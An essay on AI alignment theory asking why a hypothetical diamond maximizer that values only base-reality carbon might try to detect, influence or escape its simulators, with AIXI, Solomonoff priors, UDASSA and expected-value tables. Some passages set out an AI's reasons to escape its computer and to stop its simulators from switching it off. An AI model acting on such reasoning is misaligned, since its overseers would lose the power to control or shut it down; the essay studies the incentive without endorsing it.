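# Why an agent that wants diamonds in base reality may try to influence its simulators

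## What is a diamond maximizer, and why does a possible simulation trouble it?

A diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posed its design as an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to give artificial agents the goals their makers intend. The problem interested him because nobody could say how to write the program, even with unlimited computing power.

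Suppose someone builds such a machine anyway and it works. Over a few centuries it turns a planet into a ball of diamond. Along the way it learns physics and computer science, considers what advanced civilisations might do with their computers, and becomes 90% confident that the planet is data in a computer somebody else runs. This changes nothing if simulated diamonds count towards its goal. But if the goal refers only to carbon in base reality, the world that is not itself a simulation, then by the machine's own estimate there is a 90% chance that neither this planet nor the next one counts. In that case it can advance its goal only through the simulators, the beings who run the computer, because they, if anyone, can reach carbon in base reality.

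This reasoning could fail at several points. The first is the goal, since the problem arises only if "diamond" refers to something out in the world.

### Why diamond

Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time (strictly, the relativistic interval) that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. So a diamond that lasts a million years is worth a million times as much as one that lasts a year, and the agent has reason to guard its diamonds as well as make them.

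The goal is deliberately simple. Human values are complicated, so a failure to specify them for a machine could be blamed on their complexity. Choosing diamond as the goal rules out that explanation, and imagining a computer larger than physics would allow rules out limited computing power. Yudkowsky also describes a simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer sealed off from the world it acts on and never has to deal with other agents who predict its choices. This removes most puzzles about an agent that reasons about itself, but no one has solved even this version.

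Even the crisp definition needed a correction. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted it in a comment on the page with "three" where it now has "four" and asked whether that was right. Carbon atoms that bond to three others form graphite, so an agent with the uncorrected goal would have made graphite instead of diamond. Another commenter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the problem people care about.

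The definition mentions nuclei and bonds but nothing that the agent sees. A goal about inputs is much easier to write, but it gives a different agent. Suppose the designer attaches a webcam and tells the machine to maximize pictures of diamonds. It can succeed by holding a photograph in front of the lens or feeding a recording into the cable. Either forgery would satisfy an agent that wants pictures, but neither would produce any carbon for an agent that wants diamonds. The two agents also differ over simulations. The one that wants pictures has no reason to care whether its world is simulated, except that the simulators might change the pictures. The one that wants diamonds may be unable to get anything it values if its world is simulated.

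### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal agent, has a goal defined by its inputs. Devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, it has unlimited computing power and starts out knowing almost nothing. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes how it works in cycles. In each cycle, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses about its environment are all the computer programs that could be turning its actions into those observations and rewards. It discards the programs that contradict the record so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

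The weighing by simplicity goes back to a paper of 1964 by Ray Solomonoff. For a string of data $x$, the universal prior is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. (Each program counts only up to the last bit that $U$ needs in order to print $x$, so padding at the end does not create extra programs.) The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that tosses of a fair coin would happen to spell out $p$. Every additional bit halves it.

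A toy case with three programs shows the arithmetic. The data so far are 010101, and the lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 01 over and over |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010101, then 1 forever |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | describes a second computer and has it print 01 over and over |

The weights add up to 11/64. Programs A and C have a combined weight of 9/64 and both print 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 9/11, or about 82%. If a 0 arrives, B is ruled out, leaving A with 8/9 of the remaining weight and C with 1/9. A and C print the same bits forever, so no further data can change these shares, and A stays ahead only because it is shorter.

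Program C is a very small simulation. If we replace the string 01 with a world containing a planet, A corresponds to the hypothesis that the planet simply exists, and C corresponds to the hypothesis that it exists as data inside a machine in some larger world. The agent would see the same thing in both cases.

Nobody can work out the real ratio between two such hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the ratio depends on the choice of universal computer, and two choices can assign a given string probabilities that differ by any factor. The predictions are also incomputable. A computer can approach them in the limit, but with no guarantee that each step is closer than the last. AIXI has both problems, and although we can reason with its definition, we can't run it as a program.

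The simplest version of that definition fits on one line. In cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal prior again, now over programs $q$ that take the agent's actions $a$ as input and return observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The square bracket adds up the future rewards. The alternating sums and maxima cover everything that might happen and every choice the agent could then make. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an account of the theory, states the resulting guarantee that AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, if the true environment is computable and someone has fixed a time horizon or a discount rate.

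Actions, observations and rewards are the only quantities in the formula. A designer who wanted to replace the rewards with the number of diamonds would have to find that number inside a program $q$. The program's outputs have an agreed meaning, because they have to match the signals from the webcam bit for bit, but its internal workings don't. One program may track every atom in its own encoding, while another makes the same predictions from equations that don't include atoms. No general rule leads from an arbitrary program to a count of carbon atoms. Hutter notes that any ontology AIXI has, meaning its stock of basic things, is "implicit in these programs", which is fine for an agent that needs only the outputs.

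A more general version of AIXI faces the same obstacle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets the agent maximize a much wider class of utility functions than reward, partly because a user-specified utility function may be desirable for alignment. But these utilities are still assigned to interaction histories, the record of what the agent did and perceived. Two worlds that produce the same record get the same utility, even if one contains a planet of diamond and the other a computer with a file describing such a planet.

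### Ontology identification

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a world-model whose basic vocabulary may change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the problem. It imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic and may not appear in the model at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan. AIXI avoids the crisis because its inputs stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a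 proxy for those changes. A diamond maximizer cannot avoid the crisis the way AIXI does, and neither can AIXI-atomic, a variant that considers only universes made of classical atoms.

De Blanc tried a repair on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and it wants to be at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc had a program search for a translation between the two models that let each stand in for the other as well as possible when predicting the effect of a step and what the agent would see. The best result of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two inner positions of the old model. The translation preserved the goal, with the right end worth 1 and every other position worth 0.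 He presents the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and it is too slow for large ones.

Suppose an agent wants to reach the right-hand end of a corridor. If it learns that the corridor is longer than it thought, it can keep the same goal, because the longer corridor also has a right-hand end. It is harder for the agent to interpret its goal if it learns that the whole corridor is data in a computer, because the goal could then refer to the end of the simulated corridor or the end of some corridor outside the simulation. A diamond maximizer that learns its planet is simulated faces the same choice between diamonds inside the simulation and diamonds outside it.

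### The simulation argument

The 90% in the opening case was a stipulation. The usual reason for taking such a figure seriously is an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates it as the claim that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have the technology to simulate whole populations of conscious people.
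2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

If the first two are false, some civilisations survive and run many simulations, and simulated people with experiences like ours far outnumber unsimulated ones. If there are 999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and nobody can tell from their own experience which kind they are, each person should put the chance of being simulated at 99.9%.

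The argument does not by itself show that anyone is simulated, because one of the first two propositions may be true instead. Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" without giving a number. He adds that people who accept the argument often think it is obvious which proposition is true, but disagree about which one it is.

One objection is that the machine learned what computers can do by observing a world it now suspects is simulated. Bostrom replies that the disjunction holds either way. If the observations come from a simulation, the third proposition is true, and if they don't, the evidence is sound and the argument goes through. This seems right, but if the machine is simulated, it learns only that at least one simulation is running in the simulators' world. It doesn't learn whether that world contains carbon. The simulators may also live in a simulation themselves, in which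 case any carbon they have is simulated too.

It is also unclear how well the argument applies to a diamond-making machine. It counts human-like observers, and Bostrom says that the method is most solid for simulations of the simulators' own ancestors. He leaves open whether the same indifference applies across observers who are very unlike one another. So the machine needs a further premise, that many simulated machines have experiences like its own. One reason to accept this premise is that such simulations may need few resources. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* mainly discusses the malign prior argument, which says that agents inside the programs of the universal prior may shape its predictions for their own ends. The post also imagines a superintelligent oracle that humans consult about a war with aliens. The oracle reflects that a short simulation containing little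 besides itself would need few resources, and it begins to doubt that the war is real.

Bostrom suggests that simulators might take more interest in exceptional individuals, who would then have some additional reason to suspect that they are in a simulation, though he calls the epistemology of this "murky". A machine that had converted a planet into diamond would presumably count as exceptional. Bostrom also thinks it plausible that considerations about simulation could affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

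### Instrumental pull

Yudkowsky's *Instrumental pressure* describes the general pattern: other things equal, an agent with a goal G will want an event E if E helps to bring about G. His example is a paperclip maximizer, which wants control of matter because matter can become paperclips. Here, instrumental pull means the reason an agent's goal gives it to influence its simulators, even though it does not value influencing them for its own sake. The agent can have this reason without being curious about reality or having any feelings about its simulators.

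An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Yudkowsky imagines a second paperclip maximizer that loses utility for killing humans. It still has a reason to turn humans into paperclips, since that would yield paperclips, but the penalty gives it a reason not to. The diamond maximizer also has a reason not to try to influence its simulators. There is a one in ten chance that its planet is real and the simulators don't exist, in which case trying to influence them would take effort away from making real diamonds.

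The pull could lead to three kinds of behaviour. Detecting means finding out, by experiment or argument, whether the world is a simulation and who runs it. This produces no diamonds, so it is useful only if the answer could change what the machine does next. Influencing means getting the simulators to do something in their own world that they would not otherwise have done, such as making diamonds. The machine can do this without proof that it is in a simulation or a way out of it, as long as someone outside looks at the simulation and responds to what is in it. Escaping means gaining a direct way to act in the simulators' world, for instance through a copy of the machine's program on a computer there that controls a factory. The machine could then make diamonds there itself.

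## Which diamonds count if the agent's world is simulated?

A diamond maximizer has a reason to influence its simulators only if they can raise its score in a way that its own mining can't. That depends on its goal. A designer could deliberately specify that only carbon in base reality counts, but could also build an agent that acts as if this were its goal by accident, while trying to solve a different problem, as AIXI-atomic illustrates.

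### AIXI-atomic

AIXI-atomic doesn't have to find carbon in an arbitrary program, because all its hypotheses describe universes of classical atoms in the same format. The atoms are much as a chemist might have pictured them in 1900, before the nucleus was discovered. Each atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6, so the agent measures diamond by counting the type-6 objects that bond to exactly four other type-6 objects.

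Nothing in a universe of atoms marks where the agent's webcam is, so the designer stipulates that each universe contains a single computer of unlimited power, on which the agent runs. The designer also supplies a fixed rule for turning the light that falls on the webcam into predicted bits. Classical physics gets some familiar things badly wrong. For example, it predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so we can suppose that the designer adds ad hoc rules to cover everything people have observed so far.

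The agent then picks the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{u\in\mathcal A}P(u)\,D(u,a)$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of atomic universes, $P(u)$ is the probability of universe $u$ given the record so far, and $D(u,a)$ is the amount of diamond that $u$ will contain if the agent does $a$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one mentions diamonds.

Suppose somebody runs this agent in our universe. At first, atomic universes predict chemistry well enough for the agent to start making diamonds. Then it sees quantum experiments in which electrons pass through two slits and build up an interference pattern. The simple atomic universes did not predict this pattern, so the agent discards them. AIXI-atomic can't move on to a theory with quantum fields, as a physicist would, because its list contains no such universe.

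The agent can still consider two sorts of hypothesis. One is an atomic universe with a list of exceptions, one for each surprising result. The other is an atomic universe containing an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam's input. With enough surprises, the second hypothesis is shorter, even though it sounds silly to us. Suppose each exception takes 20 bits to write down and the computer takes 10,000 bits once (both numbers are invented). After 500 surprises, the two hypotheses are equally long. Each further surprise makes the list of exceptions another $2^{20}$ (about a million) times less probable relative to the computer.

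AIXI-atomic therefore comes to believe that it is a real machine with a real webcam in a classical universe, and that the scene in front of the webcam is a simulation. It doesn't count the simulated diamonds it has made so far as diamonds. Under its formula, it should now maximize the amount of diamond in the universe outside the giant computer, but it is not obvious what it would do. The record contains much evidence about the simulated physics and almost none about the atoms outside. Someone may have built the computer and may be watching what the agent does, or there may be nobody. The agent might try to attract an operator's attention, or look for an action that disturbs the computer's hardware in a useful way. It might also do something that looks like noise to us, because a tiny difference in weight between two possible outer universes happens to favour that action.

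As far as anyone knows, the outer universe doesn't exist. The designer never mentioned simulations or base reality, but wrote a definition of carbon that real carbon doesn't meet, so the agent looked for a place where something could meet it.

The common-sense response to learning nuclear physics is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. Nobody has a general formula that makes an agent do this, although a better choice of hypothesis space might help. The formula would also have to settle cases that the agent's old vocabulary could not express. For example, an agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as common carbon but has two more neutrons, is carbon. Yudkowsky's definition already settles that case, but it does not specify whether simulated carbon counts.

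### Acting for a world the agent thinks unlikely

AIXI-atomic does at least believe in its giant computer, because it gives every universe made of quarks a probability of zero. Compare it with a second agent that knows much better physics. This one is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a universe made of quarks. But its utility function returns the same number $c$ for every such universe, whatever happens there, and counts diamonds only in atomic universes. Write $\varepsilon$ for the one-in-a-million chance it leaves for those. The expected utility of an action is

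$$EU(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,c+\varepsilon\sum_{u\in\mathcal A}P(u)\,D(u,a)$$

where $P(u)$ is now the probability of $u$ on the assumption that the universe is atomic. The first term is the same for every action. In the second term, $\varepsilon$ multiplies the sum that AIXI-atomic maximizes, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which action comes out on top. So the two agents rank all actions in the same order. This would still be true if $\varepsilon$ were one in a trillion trillion. Only at exactly zero does something change, and then the agent is indifferent between all its options.

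Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them. If we asked the second whether an atomic computer was simulating its surroundings, it could honestly answer "almost certainly not" and go back to signalling the operators. To predict whether an agent will act for an outer world, we need to know both how likely it thinks that world is and what the agent's goal counts in all the other worlds.

The equivalence depends on the utility being constant across quark universes. It is not constant for a diamond maximizer that accepts ordinary carbon made of quarks, as long as the carbon is in base reality, because the diamonds on its planet count if the planet is real. That agent has to consider both the probability of each hypothesis and its leverage under it, meaning how much its actions would change what it values if the hypothesis were true.

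An agent that considers every computable universe, as the universal prior does, could still make a mistake similar to AIXI-atomic's, because it rules out universes that aren't computable. *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, by the cryptographer Hal Finney (2005), discusses a thought experiment by the computer engineer Wei Dai about halting oracles, devices that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this in general, and the universal prior gives such devices a probability of zero. Finney saw this as a reason not to base a theory of everything on that prior unless we are certain that halting oracles cannot exist.

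If an agent used the prior in a universe with a halting oracle, its best hypothesis would keep failing, because no computer in any of its hypotheses could imitate the oracle forever. So unlike AIXI-atomic, the agent would not settle on one false outer world, but it would still choose its actions for universes other than its own.

### Three scoring rules

An invented case shows how much the goal matters. An agent is 90% confident that its planet is simulated, and it assumes that any simulators live in base reality. It can dig, which turns the planet into 100 units of diamond, or signal, which uses up the planet's resources but gets any simulators to make 20 units in their own world. The last row supposes that a simulated diamond has an eighth of the measure of one in base reality, where measure is a weight for how much each thing counts.

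| Scoring rule | Expected score from digging | Expected score from signalling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diamonds count in full | 100 | 18 | Dig |
| Only diamonds in base reality count | 10 | 18 | Signal |
| Diamonds count by measure | 21.25 | 18 | Dig |

An agent that values simulated diamonds as much as real ones will dig for diamonds whether or not it believes its world is simulated. It still has some reason to care about its simulators, because its score depends on how long the diamonds last and the simulators can switch off the computer. They may well do so when they notice the agent turning a planet into diamond. So the agent has a reason to keep them from objecting, and perhaps to want a larger computer.

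If simulated diamonds count, then so do any that the agent simulates itself, and it may prefer building computers to digging, which the designer might not expect. Digging is better if the simulation tracks every atom separately, since that would presumably take more than one atom of hardware for each simulated atom. But diamond is a repeating lattice, and a short program can describe a crystal of any size. Unless the designer specifies how much detail a simulated diamond needs, the agent could do very well by writing an enormous number in a file, which is similar to showing a webcam a photograph of diamonds.

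An agent that counts only diamonds in base reality has the full instrumental incentive to influence its simulators. Its goal concerns actual diamonds, so it would gain nothing by convincing itself that the planet isn't simulated. Doing so would raise the yield it expects from digging from 10 units to 100 without creating any more diamonds.

Counting by measure gives a result in between, depending on the weight. With a weight of 1/8, digging scores 21.25 units (10 for the chance that the planet is real and 11.25 for the chance that it is simulated), so the agent digs. With a weight of 1/16, digging scores only about 15.6 units, and the agent signals instead. The two plans tie at a weight of about 1/11.

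### Are simulated diamonds real?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that simulated diamonds would be real diamonds, which challenges the usual reason for giving them no weight, that they aren't. His 2024 reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, *The Simulation Hypothesis*, defends "simulation realism", the view that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. One of his arguments is that photons are whatever behaves the way our theories describe photons behaving. Physical theories describe how things are structured and leave open what has the structure. If we live in a simulation, patterns of bits behave this way, so photons are those patterns. Learning this would tell us what photons consist of, and there would be as many of them as before.

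The same reasoning applies to carbon. If certain patterns play the role of protons, and an atom with six of them in its nucleus is bonded to four other atoms of the same kind, then that atom fits Yudkowsky's definition of diamond as written.

Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat is wrong about most of its world. He thinks experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that the vat brain's surroundings lack the ones it attributes to them. Chalmers partly agrees, because experience presents space as an absolute container and colour as a primitive quality, and a simulation has neither. But he replies that physics suggests an unsimulated world lacks them too, and that apples there are still red and people still have heights.

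Christopher Peacocke imagines a stranger world, with two dimensions of space, in which sounds affect only other sounds of similar pitch. Pitch behaves like a third dimension there, but it seems wrong to call it space. In reply, Chalmers supposes that one of our own three dimensions turned out to have been pitch all along, causing our experiences of location. He thinks we would then say that space is partly made of pitch. He admits the answer is less clear if pitch plays no role in perception.

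If simulation realism is right, it determines what the agent values only when the goal uses the word "diamond" and leaves the agent to work out what the word refers to. Simulated diamonds would then count, and they might be the only ones that do. If "diamond" means whatever plays the diamond role in the agent's own world, then carbon in the simulators' world is a different substance, and the agent has no reason to want any made there. But a designer can also write a goal that explicitly gives no value to carbon inside a simulation. An agent with that goal can accept that simulated diamonds are real and still not want them, just as a collector can want diamonds from only one particular mine.

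Chalmers treats whether a simulated world is real and how good it is to live in as separate questions. He is tempted by the thesis that life in a simulated world is roughly as good as life in an unsimulated one with the same structure and corresponding minds. He says "roughly" because an unsimulated world may gain some value from "nature or fundamentality". He also discusses Grace Helton's suggestion that many simulators may fill their worlds with people who have no minds. He agrees that such a world would be much worse to live in, though the argument that its tables are real would still hold. His case for a good life in a simulation therefore depends heavily on other minds, which a diamond maximizer doesn't care about. It could instead care only about fundamentality, which adds a small amount of value in Chalmers's account.

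### Weighing diamonds by description length

Counting by measure seems like a sensible compromise, but it requires a way to assign the weights. The best-known candidate is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Finney (2005) summarized it in *UD + ASSA*, a post to a mailing list about the idea that everything possible exists. Dai came up with UDASSA, but recalls in *udt2 and against ud assa* that he later moved away from it.

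The universal distribution is another name for the universal prior. *Summary of UDASSA* treats it as a measure on patterns of information, so a pattern has a measure of roughly $2^{-K}$ if the shortest program that prints it is $K$ bits long. Under the self-selection assumption, you then reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, with higher-measure moments more likely to be drawn.

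For observers like us, *Summary of UDASSA* expects the shortest programs to have two parts, one that creates a universe and one that picks the observer out of it. If the world $W$ takes $\ell(W)$ bits and the directions $x$ for finding the observer take $\ell(x)$ bits, the measure is about

$$2^{-(\ell(W)+\ell(x))}$$

*Summary of UDASSA* gives a measure to integers and whole universes as well as observers, and concedes that the theory seems to allow that you might be a table or the number 3. Diamonds therefore have a measure too, and an agent could weight each diamond by its measure. This is an extra step, since UDASSA is about who you should expect to be and doesn't specify what an agent should want.

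An agent that took the step might well favour base reality. A program can point to a diamond there by creating the world and giving a location. To point to a simulated diamond, it also has to find the computer and specify how the computer's memory encodes atoms before it can give a location. If the additional instructions take three bits, the simulated diamond has a weight of 1/8, as in the table. They would presumably take far more. At 70 bits the weight drops below $10^{-21}$, and for most purposes the agent behaves as though only base reality counted.

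The simulated diamond doesn't always need the longer description. In a vast universe, picking out one unremarkable planet among $2^{200}$ takes about 200 bits, and a diamond inside the only computer in the universe may take fewer. Diamonds in separate copies of a simulated world also add to the agent's score. If each copy takes about as many bits to specify, running eight copies makes up for a description that is three bits longer. This gives the agent a new reason to influence its simulators, because it can raise its score by getting them to run its world more times.

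The agent might even want the computer running its world to have thicker wires. If the directions pick out individual atoms, a computer two atoms thick contains two layers that each carry out the simulation, so everything in the simulation counts double. If the directions follow the computation instead, thickness hardly matters. We don't know which kind of directions is shorter.

That ignorance extends to nearly everything the theory might be used for. The division into a world and a set of directions is itself a guess, because the shortest program may mix the two in a way nobody would think of. Even if the division holds, the weights can look absurd. For example, two identical diamonds might be in vaults numbered 1 and 10, which are 1 and 1010 in binary. If the shortest directions used vault numbers, the second diamond would take three more bits to specify, and the agent would sacrifice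 seven diamonds in vault 10 to save one in vault 1.

The shortest directions probably don't involve vault numbers, but whatever they do involve will produce equally steep penalties, because each extra bit halves the weight. Unlike a rough Bayesian calculation, which at least resembles the ideal one, a rough estimate of these weights is only a guess at the result of an uncomputable calculation.

A diamond is a lattice of carbon, which is much easier to define in the language of physics than an observer is. Applying UDASSA to diamonds therefore avoids the common complaint that, because observers are hard to define, it is puzzling that short programs should single them out instead of, say, quarks.

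A more serious problem is that the weights, like the universal prior itself, depend on the choice of universal computer. To treat one computer's distribution as the objective measure, we would need a reason to prefer that computer, and Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, says we don't know what such a reason might look like. *Summary of UDASSA* defends the measure on the grounds that any two of the distributions agree up to a constant factor. When someone predicts a long sequence, enough data will outweigh that constant. But no observation bears on how much a simulated diamond is worth, so data can't outweigh the constant when an agent compares diamonds. In the table, a factor of two is enough to switch the agent from digging to signalling.

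Dai's objection seems to refute the idea that the agent could discover the correct weights. A designer could still write weights into the goal as a plain preference. But a prior over programs may already make the agent less confident that it is simulated, because that hypothesis takes more bits to write. The designer would have to avoid counting those bits again in the weights.

### Can a goal refer to base reality?

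A goal that counts only diamonds in base reality avoids these weights, but "base reality" must then refer to something definite. The simulators may live in a simulation too, and so may whoever runs that one. Unlimited nesting doesn't by itself prevent the agent from assigning probabilities. Suppose each layer of simulation adds three bits to a hypothesis. The weights are then 1, 1/8, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 8/7. Dividing each weight by 8/7 gives the agent's probabilities, which are 7/8 for no simulation, 7/64 for one layer, and 7/512 for two. These figures leave out Bostrom's argument from the number of simulated people, and like all such weights they depend on the choice of computer.

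Under some hypotheses, base reality contains no carbon. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, and in principle it can carry out any computation, including a simulation of our physics. Its rules are so short that a program that runs the grid until our physics appears might be shorter than one that specifies our physics directly. In that case, base reality would be a grid. The layers of simulation could also conceivably go down forever, with no base reality at all. In both cases, the amount of diamond in base reality is zero whatever the agent does. The agent's utility is again constant, so it ignores these possibilities, however likely it thinks they are, and acts as if base reality contains carbon.

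It is harder to say what makes a world simulated. For Chalmers, learning that we are in a simulation means learning that our particles consist of bits. When we learned that carbon consists of quarks, we didn't conclude that carbon doesn't exist. If "base" means fundamental, ordinary carbon doesn't qualify and the designer has rebuilt AIXI-atomic. If it means "not simulated", the agent needs a way to tell whether atoms arise from something simpler or are computed by a computer. A designer could count a world as simulated only if somebody built the computer. But the giant computer in the hypothesis that AIXI-atomic considers most probable may have no builder, and neither may a pattern that acts as a computer in the Game of Life.

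*Law without law* (2017) offers a theory that doesn't assume a base reality. Its one postulate is that Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior, correctly predicts what an observer will see next. From this it derives that observers will seem to live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Objective reality emerges as a statistical regularity in the long run. If that is right, there may be no base reality beneath the apparent world, and an agent that wanted diamonds there would want something that doesn't exist.

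An agent deciding whether to signal can use a rougher definition. It can call its world simulated if someone outside can change or stop that world by operating a computer. This doesn't settle whether an unattended Game of Life counts as simulated, but an agent inside one would have nobody to signal to.

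## When is it worth acting on the simulators instead of the visible world?

An agent that cares only about diamonds in base reality has to choose between digging for diamonds, in case its planet is real, and influencing the simulators, in case it isn't. We assume for now that any simulators live in base reality.

Write $p$ for the agent's credence that its world is simulated, and $B$ for the number of diamonds it could dig if the planet is real. Let $G$ be the number of diamonds the simulators would add if they responded to the agent, and let $q$ be the chance that they would respond, supposing that they exist. Trying to influence them has the higher expected value when

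$$p\,q\,G>(1-p)\,B$$

In an invented example, an agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. Digging would yield $10^{30}$ diamonds if the visible world is base reality. If it is a simulation, trying to influence the simulators has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding the same number in base reality. Digging is then worth $0.001\times10^{30}=10^{27}$ diamonds in expectation, while influence is worth $0.999\times10^{-6}\times10^{30}$, or about $10^{24}$. So the agent should dig, although it is almost certain that digging will yield no diamonds in base reality.

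The two plans tie when $q=(1-p)B/(pG)$, which is about 0.001 in this example. The break-even chance falls as the agent becomes more confident that it is in a simulation and as the simulators' world offers more diamonds.

| Credence in a simulation | Break-even chance if $G=B$ | Break-even chance if $G=1000B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 999 | 1 in 999,000 |

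In the earlier example of digging and signalling, the signal won only because the simulators were certain to respond.

A strong argument for being in a simulation is therefore not enough to justify acting on the simulators. In *Simulation Expectation*, Teruji Thomas (2021) argues that he is much more likely to be in a simulation than at the ground level of reality. Suppose an agent accepts a similar argument about itself, and its simulators have a one-in-a-million chance of responding to it. If the stakes are equal, it should still dig for diamonds unless it is more than 99.9999% confident that it is in a simulation. Thomas also warns against assuming that discovering many simulations would raise the odds of being in one, so the agent can't assume that investigating the world will make it that confident.

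$q$ depends on several things all happening. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson points out that people in a simulation can affect the real world only through whoever is observing them. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) predicts that simulators will have some monitor on their simulation, but allows that humans may run some simulations without one. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that anything is monitoring the agent's planet, a one in ten chance that the monitor picks up the signal, a one in a hundred chance that the simulators care, and a one in a hundred chance that they react by making diamonds. Multiplying these guesses gives one in a million. Because they are guesses about beings the agent has never met, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

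### Signalling with spare resources

The inequality compares putting all effort into one plan with putting it all into the other, but the agent can divide its effort. In the example, influencing the simulators is worth about a thousandth as much as digging. If a small message works as well as a large one, the agent should be willing to use up to a thousandth of its resources to send one.

The agent might give up much less than that by sending a message. Its score depends on how long its diamonds last. If they will last a billion years, and waiting does no other harm, then spending the first year on signalling loses about a billionth of the score. The agent gives up $10^{18}$ diamonds in expectation for a chance at something worth $10^{24}$, so it would signal for a year and then dig for the rest of its life.

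The agent has to choose between the plans only if influencing the simulators requires giving up much of $B$. For example, they might ignore every message and respond only if the agent leaves its planet alone. Then the agent has to give up all of $B$ to have any chance at $G$, and the break-even figures in the table apply.

### The leverage reply

Many people who take the simulation argument seriously still think that an agent should behave as if its world were real. They argue that if the agent's choices make little difference to its utility under the simulation hypotheses, and a great deal of difference under the ordinary ones, then the ordinary hypotheses will determine what it does even if they are much less probable. In other words, utility has a lower variance under the simulation hypotheses.

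David Matolcsi applies this reasoning to himself in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. People spend very little time thinking about simulations, but simulators might be especially interested in the moments when they do. So while he was writing about the subject alone at his desk, his best guess was that he was in a small temporary simulation containing only himself. He supposed that it was one of many branches of a larger simulation and that the simulators would delete most of them when he finished. He thought there was a decent chance that he would see a thank-you message in the sky before his branch ended.

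But he says he wouldn't have taken a $100 bet on seeing the message, because the money would be worthless if the simulators were about to delete him. It would be worth most in base reality, where he could spend it on helping humanity survive and eventually gain vast resources. He therefore bets "as if I was living in base reality", with a small allowance for the chance that he is in a simulation whose results matter to the simulators. He thinks this allowance should grow once humanity gets through its most dangerous period.

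*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) quotes a blunter version of this argument from Michael Vassar. If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

The reply that little is at stake in a small simulation works well for someone who wants to help the people around them, because such a simulation contains few people. It is less convincing for the diamond maximizer. If its planet is simulated, the agent could gain carbon in the simulators' world, possibly more than it could ever have mined. The simulation's small size therefore doesn't make the stakes low for this agent. To justify ignoring the simulators, it has to argue that they are unlikely to respond, which is a claim about $q$.

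Matolcsi considers a related case, in which people in a simulation receive rewards in a huge outer universe. He answers that deciding correctly would matter even more if one were in the outer universe oneself. That seems right if the outer universe also contains an unsimulated copy of the agent. But the simulators may have invented the physics of the agent's world, so nothing like the agent may exist outside a simulation. In that case, the agent has something to gain through the simulators, and there is no real copy that could be digging for diamonds instead.

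Some people say that reality is whatever you should consider relevant. On this view, even an exact simulation of you can be as irrelevant as a large number on paper that happens to encode your mind. If an agent has a stated goal, we can check what is relevant to it. For an agent that wants diamonds in base reality, the number on paper is irrelevant because it leads to no diamonds, and so is a simulation that nobody looks at. A simulation whose owners act on its results could lead to some, so the agent should consider it relevant.

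### Larger worlds contain more simulations

The worked example treats $p$ and the stakes as independent, but they are connected. A universe with more matter to turn into diamond can also hold more computers, and so more simulations. Tomasik's paper calculates how much this matters for a different choice, between helping beings on Earth soon and trying to shape the far future.

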